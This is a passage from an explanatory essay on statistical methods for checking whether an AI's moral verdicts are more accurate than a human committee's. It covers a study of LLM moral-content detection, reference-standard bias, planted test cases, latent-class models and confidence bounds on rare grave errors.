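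The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed a moral concern in 19.4 per cent of the cases where one was present, while the human annotators missed 52.7 per cent. But the models flagged a concern that was not there more often than the humans did, in 16.1 per cent of cases compared with 10.1 per cent.

To verify that people were missing moral content, Skorski and Landowska selected posts in which the AI had detected substantially more of it than the annotators had. An independent expert judged the AI right on most of them. One post was about whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator had marked any moral content in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 detected concerns about care, fairness and authority.

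The expert's opinion is some evidence that annotators miss things, but not that the AI is better at the task, because the paper describes no matching check of posts where people saw moral content that the AI had missed. Suppose 700 of 1,000 posts contain moral content, and a person and an AI each classify 80 per cent of posts correctly, with independent errors. The AI alone will see moral content in 160 posts, and it will be right about 112 of them. The person alone will see it in another 160, and will also be right about 112. An expert who checks only the first group will conclude that people overlook moral content, even though the AI overlooks it just as often.

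The paper's main results come from a statistical model, not from this check. The model estimates each text's correct labels and each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement between annotators. The researchers entered the AI into the model as an additional annotator, so its labels helped to determine the answers it was scored against. The FDA warns against judging a new test by a procedure that uses the test's own results, because this will probably favour the test. The effect could be considerable for the news articles, which had only about 1.3 human labels each on average.

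The choice of reference standard may also explain a reversal between two papers by the same researchers. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), published a month earlier, counted a concern as present if any annotator had marked it. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5 per cent of the sanctity concerns in the Reddit comments. In the later paper, it missed 7.9 per cent. The earlier standard includes doubtful concerns that the later one can discount, though differences in the instructions given to the model may also have contributed.

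Some newspapers reported the later study under headlines such as "AI better than humans on moral issues". Landowska's own university, Kozminski University, says in *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* that the work does not claim that machines are morally superior. Detecting that a text raises a question of fairness is also different from deciding what would be fair.

### Reviewing agreements as well

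The most direct remedy is to send the panel a random sample of cases where the AI and the committee agreed. In an invented example, Hawkins and colleagues sort 3,000 samples into four groups by whether each of two tests was positive or negative. They apply a perfect resolver to 200 samples from each group and weight the results by group size. This takes 800 resolver tests, whereas an equally precise estimate from an unsorted sample would take about 1,450. The new test's estimated sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, rises from 90 to 95.6 per cent.

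The hospital could review all 320 disagreements and 100 of the 680 agreements. Mixing the two sets would keep reviewers from knowing which cases were disputed. If the panel were always right, it would find about six shared mistakes in the sample of 100, and the hospital could estimate about 40 among all 680 agreements.

The lenient panel's result would be much harder to interpret, because that panel rejects 10 per cent of right verdicts and only half of wrong ones. It would reject about 12 of the 100 agreed verdicts, but nine of those 12 would be right. A hospital that counted every rejection as a mistake would estimate about 84 shared mistakes, twice the real number.

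The FDA therefore requires both a resolver that counts as a reference standard and a sample of the agreements. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think researchers still need to establish whether sampling agreements removes enough of the bias. For moral verdicts, a random sample gives the panel a more representative set of cases but does not make the panel more accurate.

### Planting cases with agreed answers

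Cases with obvious answers can expose a panel that is too easily persuaded, and can also show how often it is wrong. The hospital would mix these cases in with the real files without telling reviewers which they were. The AI would argue for the wrong verdict in some and the right one in others. Laboratories similarly add a known virus to a clean sample to check whether a test detects it.

Let *s* be the share of right AI verdicts that the panel endorses in the planted cases, *f* the share of wrong ones it endorses, and *v* the share of real disputes in which it sides with the AI. The AI's verdict is then right in a share *q* of those disputes, where

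*q* = (*v* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the 1,000-case example, *v* is 0.7, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.5, so *q* is 0.5. The correction shows that the AI and the committee were equally good.

The result is sensitive to small errors in *f*, though. If the hospital estimated *f* as 0.4, it would conclude that the AI was right in 60 per cent of disputes, but an estimate of 0.6 would give 33 per cent. The hospital needs about 100 planted cases with wrong verdicts to measure *f* to within 10 percentage points, and a similar number with right verdicts to measure *s*.

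Planted cases tend to be easy because they need answers that almost everyone accepts. A panel might reject 90 per cent of the wrong verdicts in easy cases but only half of those in hard ones. If the hospital used the easy cases to set *f* at 0.1, it would calculate from the formula that the AI was right in 75 per cent of the disputes. The FDA uses the term "spectrum bias" for a similar problem in medicine, where a study that leaves out difficult patients makes a test look better than it will be in practice.

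The hospital could make planted cases harder by hiding the decisive fact, such as a note on page 40 of the file that a patient had refused ventilation. Reviewers who found the note would agree on the answer, but they would have to read carefully to find it. This would test how well they catch omissions, but not how well they weigh future years of life against early arrival, because that question has no agreed answer.

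Planted cases can also help set the voting rule. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. The hospital could use its planted cases to choose between a simple majority and a four-to-one rule, as long as it chooses before seeing the votes in the real disputes.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Latent-class models are meant to estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement alone. They treat the right answer as hidden (latent) and estimate the error rates that would explain how often the judges agree. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979, with anaesthetists' assessments of patients as an example, and Skorski and Landowska used a variant of it.

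The basic idea needs only three judges. Suppose the AI, the committee and the panel each decide the same cases separately, without seeing one another's verdicts. For each judge, let *a* be the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, so that a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has an *a* of 0.8. For each pair, let *d* be the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. If errors are independent and each judge is equally reliable whichever option is right, *d* is the product of the two judges' values of *a*. It follows that

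*a*<sub>AI</sub><sup>2</sup> = (*d*<sub>AI, committee</sub> × *d*<sub>AI, panel</sub>) / *d*<sub>committee, panel</sub>.

Suppose the AI and the committee agree in 74 per cent of cases, the AI and the panel in 66, and the committee and the panel in 62. The values of *d* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The AI's *a* is therefore the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. The same method gives 80 per cent for the committee and 70 for the panel. Without knowing the right answer to any case, we can calculate that the AI is more accurate than the panel, which no score based on agreement with the panel could show.

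Hui and Walter found in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers use them on two populations. In one population, two tests with yes-or-no results give three independent frequencies, which is too few to determine five unknowns: the share of people with the disease and two error rates for each test. A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, which makes six of each. According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that the tests work equally well in both, and that their errors are independent. A hospital that compared two wards would have to assume that the AI is equally accurate in both, and that the committee is too.

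The three-judge formula's main weakness is its assumption that the judges err independently. Suppose that the AI, the committee and the panel are each right 80 per cent of the time. The committee errs independently, but the AI and the panel share half their errors, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks. The AI and the panel will then agree in 80 per cent of cases, while each will agree with the committee in 68 per cent. From these rates, the formula estimates that the AI and the panel are right 89 per cent of the time and the committee 73 per cent. It overestimates the AI and the panel because they share errors, and underestimates the committee. The estimates also match the observed agreement exactly, so the hospital could not detect the problem from those figures.

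In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests, four of which tended to miss the same ill people. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they calculated a range for each test's accuracy that should include the true value about 95 per cent of the time. When their model wrongly assumed that the tests' errors were independent, the range for the fifth test's specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) included the true value only 8.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 96.9 per cent when the model allowed for the shared errors.

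Keddie and colleagues still found that assuming independent errors was much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. They recommend allowing for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure that any exist, because this usually reduces precision only slightly. But the results can depend on which errors researchers allow to be correlated. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients in Thailand, their estimates of one test's sensitivity ranged from 60 to 74 per cent across six models. The FDA advises researchers to report results from several models, since models with very different estimates can fit the same data equally well.

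Medical researchers often have some idea why tests fail together. Two blood tests may measure the same substance, for example. The sources of shared moral error are much harder to list. The AI, the committee and the panel may all have absorbed the same mistaken assumption from the society around them. A latent-class model would treat that assumption as part of the right answer, and if one of the three rejected it, the model would count the rejection as a mistake.

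### Rare, grave errors

An AI could be right more often than the committee and still be worse if its few mistakes were terrible. Suppose that a panel reviews *n* randomly chosen decisions and finds no grave errors. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the *p* for which

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*. After 300 cases with no grave errors, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. If other hospitals used the AI for 100,000 similar decisions a year, a 1 per cent rate would mean 1,000 grave errors.

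The bound is weaker if the panel can miss grave errors. If it notices only half of them, 300 clean cases support a bound of about 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that next year's cases will resemble this year's and that the AI will stay the same. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital can't simply add the old version's clean cases to the new one's.

To show that the AI makes grave errors less often than the committee, the hospital also needs the committee's rate. If the committee makes one in every 1,000 decisions, the AI needs more than 3,000 cases without a grave error to bring the upper bound on its own rate below that. The AI could decide 3,000 archived cases in a day, though reviewing them would take the panel far longer. A committee that decides 50 cases a year would need 60 years to decide that many, so the hospital will probably never know the committee's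 rate with much precision either.

Reviewers can look for grave errors more efficiently by deliberately choosing unusual cases, such as patients who have conflicting instructions, a disability that makes survival hard to estimate, or no relatives. But the hospital could not use the failure rate in these cases to estimate the rate in ordinary practice, because the cases were chosen to be difficult.

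The number of decisions the panel must review without finding a grave error depends on how much harm such an error does. Suppose a grave error does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the committee never makes a grave error, and the AI makes 50 fewer ordinary mistakes than the committee per 1,000 decisions. One grave error by the AI in every 2,000 decisions would cancel its advantage. To rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, the panel would have to review about 6,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no grave errors.
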